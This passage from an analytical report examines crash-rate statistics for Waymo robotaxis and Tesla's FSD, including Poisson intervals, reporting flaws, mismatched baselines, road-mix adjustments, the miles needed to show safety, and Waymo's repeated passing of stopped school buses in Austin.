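| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 3.60 | 0.44 to 13.0 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 0.99 to 1.64 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Austin is the only city where Waymo did worse than human drivers, and it did so on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Crash counts vary by luck even when the underlying risk stays the same. The usual model for this is the Poisson distribution. If a fleet should have λ crashes on average over some distance, the probability that it actually has k is:

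P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

The 95% interval contains every value of λ, the expected number of crashes, that is reasonably compatible with the two observed. It runs from λ = 0.24, where two or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, to λ = 7.22, where two or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 0.555 million miles gives rates of 0.44 and 13.0 crashes per million miles.

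The Austin data thus don't show whether Waymo's cars crash more or less often than human drivers. They are compatible with a crash rate 87% lower than the human rate and with one nearly four times as high. With one fewer crash, the table would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate instead of 3% above it. IIHS's press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives the excess as 4%, apparently from unrounded rates.

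More driving has since narrowed the range. Waymo had covered 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026 and reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, which implies about 11 crashes. The range for 11 crashes over that distance is 0.26 to 0.93 per million miles, far below Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 for human drivers.

San Francisco's result is harder to explain, because 25 crashes are too many to dismiss as noise. Santa Monica Next suggests that the small reduction there may reflect inconsistencies in what reaches the police, and the institute's tables support this. Injury crashes make up 53% of the crashes involving human drivers in San Francisco's police records but 29% in Phoenix's. One likely reason is that San Francisco police record fewer minor crashes, which would lower the human rate and make Waymo look worse. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold ($300, against $1,000 in California).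 When Teoh and colleagues count only injury crashes, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco is 76%, much closer to the 81% in Phoenix and 77% in Los Angeles.

Waymo's own injury figures rank the cities differently, with the largest reduction in San Francisco (90%) and the smallest in Los Angeles (65%). Its human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. The correction for under-reporting explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, since IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark toward the dense streets where its cars work. Waymo also puts its own cars' rate at 0.67, compared with 0.31 from IIHS. The two figures cover different years, and Waymo counts every alleged injury, even that of a passenger who complains of a sore neck and goes home. Both methods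 are defensible and find a large reduction, but neither shows precisely how much safer a Waymo is in San Francisco.

### Flaws in the reports themselves

All these counts are based on forms that companies fill in. Jang's study of crash types found flaws in the federal files that also affect crash rates.

Tows are an unreliable sign of a severe crash because fleets tow even lightly damaged cars. Jang points out that damage could hardly explain why the automated car is towed so much more often than the other vehicle, since the automated car is usually stationary when the other vehicle hits it. If any tow makes a crash severe, 29% of the crashes from 2021 to 2024 were severe, compared with 14% if only tows of the other party's vehicle count. IIHS avoided most of this problem by considering why each car was towed.

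Empty cars lower the injury rate for driverless crashes because there are fewer people who can be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. In the crashes that Jang compared for severity, somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. For driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%. Leaving out the empty cars shrinks the gap from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, so they account for about 42% of it.

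That 42% concerns how often a crash injures someone, not how often the cars crash, so it should not be subtracted from Waymo's advantage per mile. The institute's data allow a rough estimate of the effect on the injury rate. Of its 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car. If those had injured people as often as the other 33 did, and every crash of unknown severity had injured someone, Waymo would have had about 29 injury crashes, or 0.58 per million miles. That would be 61% below the human rate of 1.49, compared with the reported reduction of 81%.

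Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that robotaxis should do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis because they carry fewer people. About half of Waymo's miles in California are empty, and the share has not fallen much as the service has grown. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, still put it at nearly half, based on state data for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo accepts that empty cars explain part of its injury reduction but doubts they explain most of it, because its figures also include injuries to people outside the car. Its better argument is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries.

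The label "driverless" causes trouble mainly for comparisons between companies. Cruise used the code for a remote operator, so a researcher who wants to include both fleets has to count crashes under that code as well as Waymo's. That raises Jang's total for 2021 to 2024 from 456 crashes to 576. But the remote code doesn't distinguish a person who was steering the car from one who was only available to advise it, and steering remotely is arguably human driving. The institute's 68% figure isn't affected because it covers only Waymo.

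The institute's count relied on the narratives, so facts missing from them are a more serious problem for it. Jang found no mention of the police in the narratives of at least 237 of the 512 crashes for which the form listed a police agency. The narratives of at least 18 of 241 injury crashes leave out the injury.

Teoh and colleagues also checked how often the forms noted police involvement. They found it in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the possible cases and 68% of the clear ones. They conclude that their method, if anything, overcounted the automated cars' crashes, since the police apparently never dealt with many of the crashes it counted. The percentages don't quite support that conclusion, because they work out to about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 the researchers counted, and about half of the 180 are crashes they excluded.

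Some of those probably should not be counted, because police may attend a scrape with a robotaxi that they would ignore between two private cars. A harsh test is to count them all anyway. If the 16% holds for driverless Waymo cars, the count rises from 64 crashes to about 113, the rate rises to 2.3 per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers falls from 68% to 44%.

A company's wording can also affect who seems to have hit whom. In 26 crashes, the contact points recorded on the form show that the automated car was the striking vehicle. Jang's language model, which read only the narratives, identified it as the striking vehicle in 7 of those crashes, even though it was instructed to ignore fault and consider only the contact. Human readers may be less influenced by the wording, but IIHS also used the narratives to identify the striking vehicle, so its finding that automated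 cars struck the other party in only 14% of the reportable crashes deserves some caution.

### Where the recounts agree

The caution is unnecessary for rear-end crashes. Jang used the contact fields instead of the narratives and found that automated cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal by construction. The institute counted two driverless Waymo cars that rear-ended another vehicle and 13 that were rear-ended, a ratio of about 15 to 100. Jang and the institute also both found unusually few single-vehicle crashes.

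Teoh and colleagues report that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, but their interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. In Waymo's longer record, front-to-rear crashes show one of the smallest improvements of any crash type. Cars that rarely hit anyone can still brake in ways that surprise the driver behind, and these data neither show nor rule out that Waymo's cars do so.

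The analyses all support a lower rate of police-reported and injury crashes for Waymo in the cities where it has driven many miles, even under the harsh assumptions above. An earlier count by Waymo's researchers, covering 7.1 million miles, had already found 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The size of the reduction and how widely it applies remain unsettled.

The outside check on Waymo's crash rate is out of date. The institute's data end in December 2024 and cover 50 million of the 271 million miles in Waymo's current figures. Only Waymo has analyzed the rest, which is more than four-fifths of the total. Repeating the check will get harder as the fleet grows. Teoh and colleagues call coding the narratives by hand unsustainable and want companies to report standardized mileage by month and location, which would also let researchers calculate rates for Waymo's competitors.

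The roads are not well matched either. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transportation technology center, told Zipper that it isn't fair to compare cars that mostly drive on streets of 35 mph or less with people who drive everywhere. Both Waymo and IIHS left out freeways, which partly answers the objection. But 48% of Waymo's crashes in the institute's count happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and no one has the mileage by speed limit needed to adjust the rates. Crashes on slow streets are milder, but these streets also have more junctions, pedestrians and parked cars per mile, so it isn't obvious which way the overall rate is biased. Deaths are rarer still, and comparing death rates would take far more miles than Waymo has driven.

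In October 2026 the Los Angeles Times returned to the simplest measure, the number of collisions. *Waymo Robotaxi* (Song, 2026) reports that the newspaper's analysis found 69 Waymo collisions in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. Waymo responded that its collisions per million miles had fallen from about 57 in 2023 to 13.7 in 2024, 6.7 in 2025 and under 6 in 2026. The two sets of figures are consistent, because 219 collisions at 6.7 per million miles imply about 33 million miles in 2025, more than six times the 5 million driven in 2024.

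The decline is less impressive than it looks. Waymo drove only 140,000 driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2023, so that year's rate of 57 is based on about eight collisions. The higher reporting threshold of June 2025 may also have lowered the later rates, by an amount that depends on how many minor crashes the county total still included from California's own records.

The 2026 collisions appear to have been mostly minor, with the Waymo car often passive. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, traced the numbers to a public dashboard that Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues built from government data. The robotaxi was stationary in 82 of the 186 collisions and going straight in 65. Just over 80% caused no apparent injury, and about 15% caused a possible injury. According to Song, Raifman thinks the cars are probably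 safer than human drivers in the conditions where they now operate, but doesn't extend that judgment to other conditions.

The dashboard also seems to conflict with Waymo on serious injuries. Less than 1% of the 2026 collisions involved a suspected serious injury, which for 186 collisions means one. Waymo says it has had no crash with a serious injury or death in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where it would expect about 11 from human drivers over that distance. Both can be true, because Waymo's figure stops at the end of June while the dashboard runs to early October, and because Waymo counts an injury as serious only once a police report confirms it. The date of that collision and its police report would show whether the two sources conflict.

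## Disputed denominators: Tesla's figures and the choice of comparison

The dispute over Waymo's crash rate is mainly about which crashes to count, while the dispute over Tesla's is more about which driving to compare it with. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise throughout. Cars using it in North America had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles between January and October 2025. They went either 7.6 or only 1.9 times as far between crashes as other cars, depending on which other cars one chooses and whether one adjusts for the type of road.

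### How Tesla counts

The 382 crashes come from Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence that the company compiled for European regulators. Tesla calls a collision "major" if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once. It calls a collision "minor" if no such restraint fires but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Tesla took both definitions from a federal rule on crash recorders.

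Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact because, the company says, drivers need time to notice a hazard and take over. Its public safety report separates highways from all other roads, while the dashboard has four classes: highways, arterials (main roads for through traffic), urban collectors (the busier streets within a town) and local access roads.

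Tesla calculates its figure for the average American vehicle by dividing the government's estimate of all miles driven by the number of vehicles in one of NHTSA's crash samples. That sample covers police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Tesla rejected NHTSA's general sample of police-reported crashes as too mild, since about 72% of those crashes in 2023 caused only property damage, and it rejected the federal file of fatal crashes as too severe.

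The federal sources don't divide crashes into highway and non-highway in a way that matches Tesla's data. Tesla therefore assumed that the average vehicle's risk varies between roads in the same proportion as that of its own manually driven cars:

US highway rate = US overall rate × (manual Tesla highway rate ÷ manual Tesla overall rate)

This has an odd consequence. Dividing FSD's highway rate by this estimate gives:

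(FSD highway rate ÷ manual Tesla highway rate) × (manual Tesla overall rate ÷ US overall rate)

The second bracket is the same for every type of road, so Tesla's highway comparison with the average American is its comparison between Teslas with FSD on and off, multiplied by a constant. It contains no federal information about highways. The same is true for minor collisions, which Tesla also scaled from its own fleet. Tesla concedes that its assumptions could skew the national average in either direction, and calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one.

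### From ten times safer to three

In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car on FSD was "10x safer". Board chair Robyn Denholm repeated the figure at the shareholder meeting that November. A May 2026 Reuters investigation traced most of the advantage to a mismatch in how events were defined.

Teslas using driver assistance went 6.36 million miles between crashes in the third quarter of 2025, according to Gioino's *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (2026). In May 2026, Tesla's safety page listed 660,000 miles between crashes for the average American, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026). The first figure is 9.6 times the second, or roughly ten times.

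But the 6.36 million miles is the distance between crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the 660,000 is the distance between tow-away crashes. Many cars need a tow after a crash too mild to set off airbags. The federal sample also records airbag deployments, so Tesla could have used airbag crashes for both figures. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, made that comparison for Reuters and found that Teslas using driver assistance went about three times as far between airbag crashes as the average vehicle. Two other researchers checked the calculation.

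In November 2025 Tesla removed its older Autopilot feature from the figures. Autopilot is meant for highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so including it had raised the average distance between crashes. The claim fell to seven times safer, or 85% fewer crashes. By May 2026 the safety page gave 5.3 million miles between crashes for FSD, eight times the 660,000-mile baseline. Tesla still used the tow-away baseline, so the same correction by a factor of three would reduce the claims of seven and eight times to about 2.3 and 2.7.

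Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer than the average driver, because other problems with the comparison remain.

### Problems that remain after the correction

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8. Newer cars of most brands have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, so the age gap makes Tesla's safety figures look better. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but data from Tesla's own fleet give some indication. In 2025, manually driven Teslas without active safety features, mostly early models, had 1.18 major collisions per million miles, 2.3 times the rate of 0.51 for manually driven Teslas with those features. FSD was not involved in either rate, although the two groups may also differ in their drivers.

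Tesla's crash count and the federal baseline both omit some crashes. Tesla learns of crashes from signals that its cars send automatically. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* mentions several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data because the car was too badly damaged. This lowers Tesla's count by an unknown amount, and the missing crashes are among the worst. The federal baseline leaves out unreported crashes, which makes the average driver look safer. That error is probably smaller for tow-away crashes than for minor ones, but its size is also unknown.

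These errors may partly cancel out. Benedetti's result implies that the average American vehicle has an airbag crash about every 2 million miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have a major collision about as often, every 1.97 million miles, even though these cars are much newer than average. Either the national figure misses many crashes, or Tesla's drivers crash more often than expected given their cars' equipment.

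The five-second window favors FSD. If a driver switches the system off and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving, which lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the manual-driving rate Tesla compares it with. Under the General Order's 30-second window, the same crash would be reportable. Koopman argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. But a 30-second window would also include some crashes that the driver caused after taking over. Tesla could calculate its rates under both windows from its logs, but outsiders cannot.

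As with Waymo's remote helpers, human supervision limits what the crash rate shows about the software alone. Former Tesla employees told Reuters about videos in which FSD failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks and the driver took over at the last second. Those miles count as crash-free. This doesn't bias a comparison between driving with FSD and driving without it, and Tesla credits the safety record partly to drivers' ability to take control. How much supervision lowers the crash rate depends on how many interventions prevented a crash, which Tesla's crash rates don't show.

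Drivers also choose when to use the system. Research that Reuters cites found that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. FSD miles are then easier on average than manual miles, which biases the comparison in FSD's favor by an unknown amount.

Tesla has extended its comparison to deaths, saying that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. For that to happen, FSD-equipped Teslas would have to replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and each would have to be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced.

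### Goodall's adjustment for roads and drivers

Unlike most of these problems, differences in road type can be corrected with fairly little data. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) shows how, using Tesla's reports on Autopilot from 2018 to 2021. The results don't cover FSD, which Tesla had released to only a few users at the time, but the method still applies.

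Tesla had reported 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than with active safety features alone. However, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with 30% of manual miles. The adjustment estimates the crash rate that a fleet would have had on a different mix of roads. In condensed form it is:

adjusted rate = reported rate × (Σ wᵢqᵢ) ÷ (Σ wᵢpᵢ)

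Here pᵢ is the share of the fleet's miles on road type i, and qᵢ is the share in the comparison mix. The weight wᵢ is the crash rate on road type i divided by the rate on all roads. Goodall took the weights, 0.58 for freeways and 1.17 for other roads, from a study that recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars. In that study, 28% of miles were on freeways.

In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's reported rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. The adjustment multiplies this by (0.58 × 0.28 + 1.17 × 0.72) ÷ (0.58 × 0.93 + 1.17 × 0.07), or 1.617, which gives 38.6. The rate for manual driving barely changes, from 48.8 to 49.5, because its mix of roads was already close to the target. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Its average advantage across all eleven quarters falls from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot has a higher crash rate than manual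 driving.

The same formula can adjust for driver age. Tesla's owners include few people under 25, who crash about twice as often as average. Adjusting Tesla's crash rate to the age mix of all American drivers raises it by about 11%. The adjustment matters when comparing Tesla's owners with the general public, but not when comparing the same owners with Autopilot on and off.

Goodall's figures for the share of driving on each type of road came from only 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, driven mostly around Boston. The method also assumes that Tesla drivers' risk differs between freeways and other roads by the same factor as everyone else's. The 10% is therefore a rough estimate, but the direction of the correction is clear.

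The choice of comparison group can matter more than the mix of roads. In January 2023 Tesla revised its past reports and merged its two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, compared the old and new versions. The merged rate averaged 71.3 crashes per 100 million miles, higher than the rate for either original category (48.7 and 69.7). Merging two categories should give a rate between the original two, so the underlying data must also have changed.

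For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's old report implied that cars on Autopilot went 2.0 times as far between crashes as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The revised report combined manually driven Teslas with and without those features, and implied that cars on Autopilot went 4.7 times as far as this merged group. Autopilot's crash rate fell by only a tenth between the reports, so most of the change came from the comparison group. Tesla said that it had removed duplicates, invalid mileage records and events in which no restraint had deployed. Goodall found that this did not adequately explain why the merged group's crash rate was so close to that of cars without active safety features, since surveys suggest that most drivers leave those features on.

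### The European dashboard

*Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla presented its self-published safety figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands. The dashboard that Tesla opened to the public around the start of September 2026 is much better evidence, because it gives crash counts and miles for each class of road, with confidence intervals, and compares Teslas with Teslas.

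Comparing the FSD group with the manual group removes the mismatch between airbags and tows, because the same sensors and definitions apply to both. It also removes most of the gap in vehicle age, though some may remain because Tesla restricted the FSD group to cars with its newer Hardware 4 computer and described no such limit for the manual group.

In North America, cars using FSD had fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features: 45% fewer on highways, 69% fewer on arterials, 50% fewer on urban collectors and 40% fewer on local roads. All four differences are statistically significant.

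The pooled figures still need the kind of adjustment Goodall made, because 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. On all roads combined, cars using FSD went 2.5 times as far between major collisions as manually driven cars. Reweighting the FSD miles to match the manual mix of roads reduces this to 1.9 times. The table shows how much the choice of comparison changes the result for the same 382 crashes.

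| Compared with | Miles per crash, comparison group | Miles per crash, FSD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US vehicle, tow-away crashes | 0.66 million | 5.0 million | 7.6 |
| Manual Teslas without active safety features | 0.85 million | 5.0 million | 5.9 |
| Average US vehicle, airbag crashes (implied by Benedetti's result) | about 2 million | 5.0 million | about 2.5 |
| Manual Teslas with active safety features | 1.97 million | 5.0 million | 2.5 |
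| The same, with FSD on the manual mix of roads | 1.97 million | 3.8 million | 1.9 |

The dashboard does not resolve several objections, some of which Tesla acknowledges. The company cannot adjust its fleet data for weather, time of day, congestion or difficult maneuvers such as unprotected turns, and it describes its results as associations, not as proof of cause. If drivers tend to switch FSD off before a difficult junction, the risk is counted in the manual group, even though both groups are on the same class of road. The five-second window and the role of the supervising driver are also unchanged.

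The American results also don't apply directly to Europe. European drivers of Teslas with active safety features had 0.117 major collisions per million highway miles, nearly the same as the 0.118 for American cars using FSD.

Tesla has since added data from European customers. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports 12 collisions in 102.1 million km with FSD and 627 in 1,295.7 million km of manual driving, a ratio of 4.1. Alvarez does not say how severe a collision had to be to be counted. FSD was again driven more on highways than manual cars were, and adjusting for that with the published counts lowers the ratio to about 3.1. The ratio is also uncertain because FSD had only 12 collisions. Even before the adjustment, its 95% interval runs from about 2.4 to 8.0. Tesla's figure had already fallen from 5.2 in July as the mileage grew.

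Tesla says it spent several months auditing the American crash data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. This is more outside scrutiny than Tesla's earlier reports received. However, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch approval file is sealed, so other researchers can't check the work.

Teslas probably have fewer airbag crashes per mile with FSD on than with it off, even on the same class of road. We don't know how much of that difference is due to FSD and how much is due to when drivers choose to use it. An experiment that told drivers at random when to use FSD would separate the two.

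### Mistakes by Tesla's critics

Outsiders have made the same kinds of errors in the opposite direction. Koopman points out that Tesla's baseline crash rate is 2.97 times higher off highways than on them, whereas federal death rates are 1.92 times higher on rural roads, and multiplies the two ratios to get a discrepancy of 5.7. But rural roads and highways are different categories, as are deaths and airbag crashes, so both ratios can be right.

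In a more prominent case, several outlets reported early in 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, which use an automated driving system, crashed four or eight times as often as human drivers. Gioino's report used the 14 crashes that Tesla had reported to NHTSA since the service opened in June 2025. The fleet had covered about 700,000 paid miles through November, which Gioino extended to an estimated 800,000 by mid-January, giving one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla says the average American has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which produces the "four times" figure. The "eight times" figure comes from a rate of one crash every 500,000 miles, which Gioino attributes to NHTSA.

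The mileage is partly a guess because it extends the total by about six weeks and starts from paid miles, which may leave out driving without a passenger.

The thresholds don't match either, since the General Order covers some very light contacts. Two of the five latest crashes happened while a robotaxi was reversing at 1 or 2 mph, too slowly to meet Tesla's definition of a minor collision. The 500,000-mile figure is close to the national distance per police-reported crash. The right benchmark for Waymo is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, or about one every 300,000 miles.

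With that benchmark, the 14 crashes in 800,000 miles come to 17.5 per million, or 5.3 times the human rate. Two alternative assumptions show how fragile this is:

- **More miles.** Suppose all 14 crashes count, but the cars drove one empty mile for every paid one, roughly as Waymo's do in California. The fleet then covered 1.6 million miles, and its rate was 2.7 times the human one.
- **Fewer crashes.** Suppose the 800,000 miles are right, but only 22% of the crashes were police-reportable, the same share as in the IIHS count. That leaves about three crashes, or 1.1 times the human rate. With so few crashes, the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 3.3 times.

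The early data therefore didn't show that the robotaxis crashed several times more often than people, but they gave no reason to think the cars were safer. Tesla also had human monitors, some in the cars and some remote, so the software alone would presumably have done worse.

### How far a fleet must drive without a death

Tesla has drawn its own conclusions from small numbers. In July 2026, its head of AI said that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The rule of three is a simple formula for the most one can conclude from a count of zero.

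Suppose a fleet has on average λ events per mile and drives n miles. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of no events is:

P(0) = e^(−λn)

The highest plausible λ is the one that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, or about 3. So n miles without an event give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n.

With no incidents in 380,000 miles, the 95% upper limit on the robotaxis' incident rate is one every 127,000 miles. Tesla estimates that the average driver goes 229,000 miles between minor collisions, so the robotaxis could still crash more often than people do. Tesla's European test fleet has a similar problem. It drove about a million miles with no collisions "due to FSD performance", but manually driven Teslas in Europe have only 0.28 major collisions per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would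 also have no major collisions over that distance about three times out of four.

Deaths are much rarer. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a fleet's rate is no higher takes:

n = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

This is the best-known result of Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). Goodall recounts that a fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years of continuous driving to cover the distance. That distance is enough only if nobody dies. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

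Showing that a fleet is somewhat better than human drivers takes even more driving. If its true death rate were 20% below the human rate, now written λ, the expected shortfall in deaths over n miles, 0.2λn, would have to exceed about 1.645 standard deviations, or 1.645 × √(0.8λn). That requires roughly 5 billion miles.

Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, almost exactly the distance required of a fleet with no deaths, but these were city miles without freeways, for which the national death rate is a poor benchmark. Tesla's robotaxis passed 1 million unsupervised miles around the start of September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this total may include supervised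 driving. Even if it doesn't, human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.1 deaths over that distance, so a record with no deaths would show almost nothing about whether the robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

FSD has covered more than enough miles to compare its death rate with the American average. Its total passed 10 billion miles in May 2026, and Tesla's driver assistance as a whole had covered about 17 billion miles (27.5 billion km) by November, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026). At the American rate, about 109 deaths would be expected over 10 billion miles, enough to detect even a modest difference. But the actual number of deaths is missing. Tesla does not list fatal crashes separately in its safety report, on the grounds that a car's computer doesn't record whether anyone died. Koopman replies that Tesla must report deaths to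 NHTSA anyway, and could also count the lawsuits and check the claims filed with its own insurance business.

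## A good average and a repeated failure: Waymo and the school buses

Tesla leaves deaths out of its safety figures. Such figures can also miss failures in which nobody gets hurt. In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. None of the known incidents ended in a collision.

### From one video to a recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator pulled out of a side street in Atlanta and came to a stopped school bus. It paused, steered around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. The agency's opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists no crashes or injuries. Because the fleet was driving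 about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Austin's school district put cameras on all its buses in 2016, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and it mails a ticket to the owner of any car they record passing a bus illegally. FOX 7 Austin reports that the 19 Waymo violations happened between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14.

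On November 5 Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on November 20 with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), which counts five violations after Waymo's letter. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car passed the bus. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

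On November 24, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped operating during those hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. A formal list of questions followed on December 3. Waymo announced a recall that week and filed it on December 10.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and explains the fault. Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to clear its path. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company sent out a fix between November 5 and November 17, so the recall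 required no further work.

The five later violations all happened by November 14, when some cars may still have had the old software. They show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but not that the correction failed.

### Violations after the fix

The first known violation after November 17 came on December 1. A Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, a district official said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* lists others on December 11, 12 and 19 and January 12. These bring the total to 24, which the district confirmed to School Transportation News for *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB, which opened its own investigation in January, mentions another on January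 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route, bringing the number of violations after the fix to at least six.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes the January 12 case in detail. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was facing the other way across an undivided four-lane street. A remote worker in Michigan then received a prompt from the car about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary and don't yet include a probable cause.

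A wrong answer from a remote worker is a different failure from the one Waymo recalled. Waymo attributed only 12 citations across all locations to the recalled fault, the earliest from September 25. If each of Austin's 19 violations led to a citation, at least seven had another cause. A correction could therefore have fully fixed the recalled fault without ending the district's violations.

### Why the injury rate doesn't settle it

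When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. This can be true even if the cars don't stop for school buses, which was the complaint. Peña's figure would have been the same if they had passed 1,900 buses instead of 19, as long as they hit nobody.

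An injury count can be a poor measure of how well a car drives. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car did better than that driver would have, yet an injury count includes this crash and omits the illegal passes, in which the cars plainly drove badly.

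The absence of collisions is also limited evidence of safety. Waymo notes in its recall report that the car's sensors and ability to avoid people kept working during the passes, which is a fair reason to think these passes were less dangerous than a distracted driver's. But by the rule of three, 25 passes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as 12%.

### Counting encounters

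The relevant exposure is the number of times a Waymo met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how often each vehicle had "encountered a stopped school bus". Waymo is the obvious source for this count, since its cars have to recognize a school bus to stop for one. It has publicly offered only Peña's statement that the fleet handles "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. Peña didn't define an encounter, which might include passing a moving bus.

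The district can't supply the number on its own, because its cameras record only cars that fail to stop and miss any Waymo that waits properly. But the district could log when and where each bus extends its stop arm, and Waymo could match those times and places with its cars' positions, which would give a count that neither side had to take on trust.

NHTSA asks for each car's total encounters to date and the software version involved in each incident, but it doesn't ask for the encounters to be broken down by version. The answer would therefore give a failure rate for the whole period but not separate rates for before and after the fix.

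Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires knowing what share of the vehicles that met stopped school buses were Waymos, which nobody has published. NewsNation reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations to all drivers since August, so Waymo's 19 were about 1 in 350. Waymos did worse than the average driver in Austin if their share of the vehicles was smaller than that, and better if it was larger.

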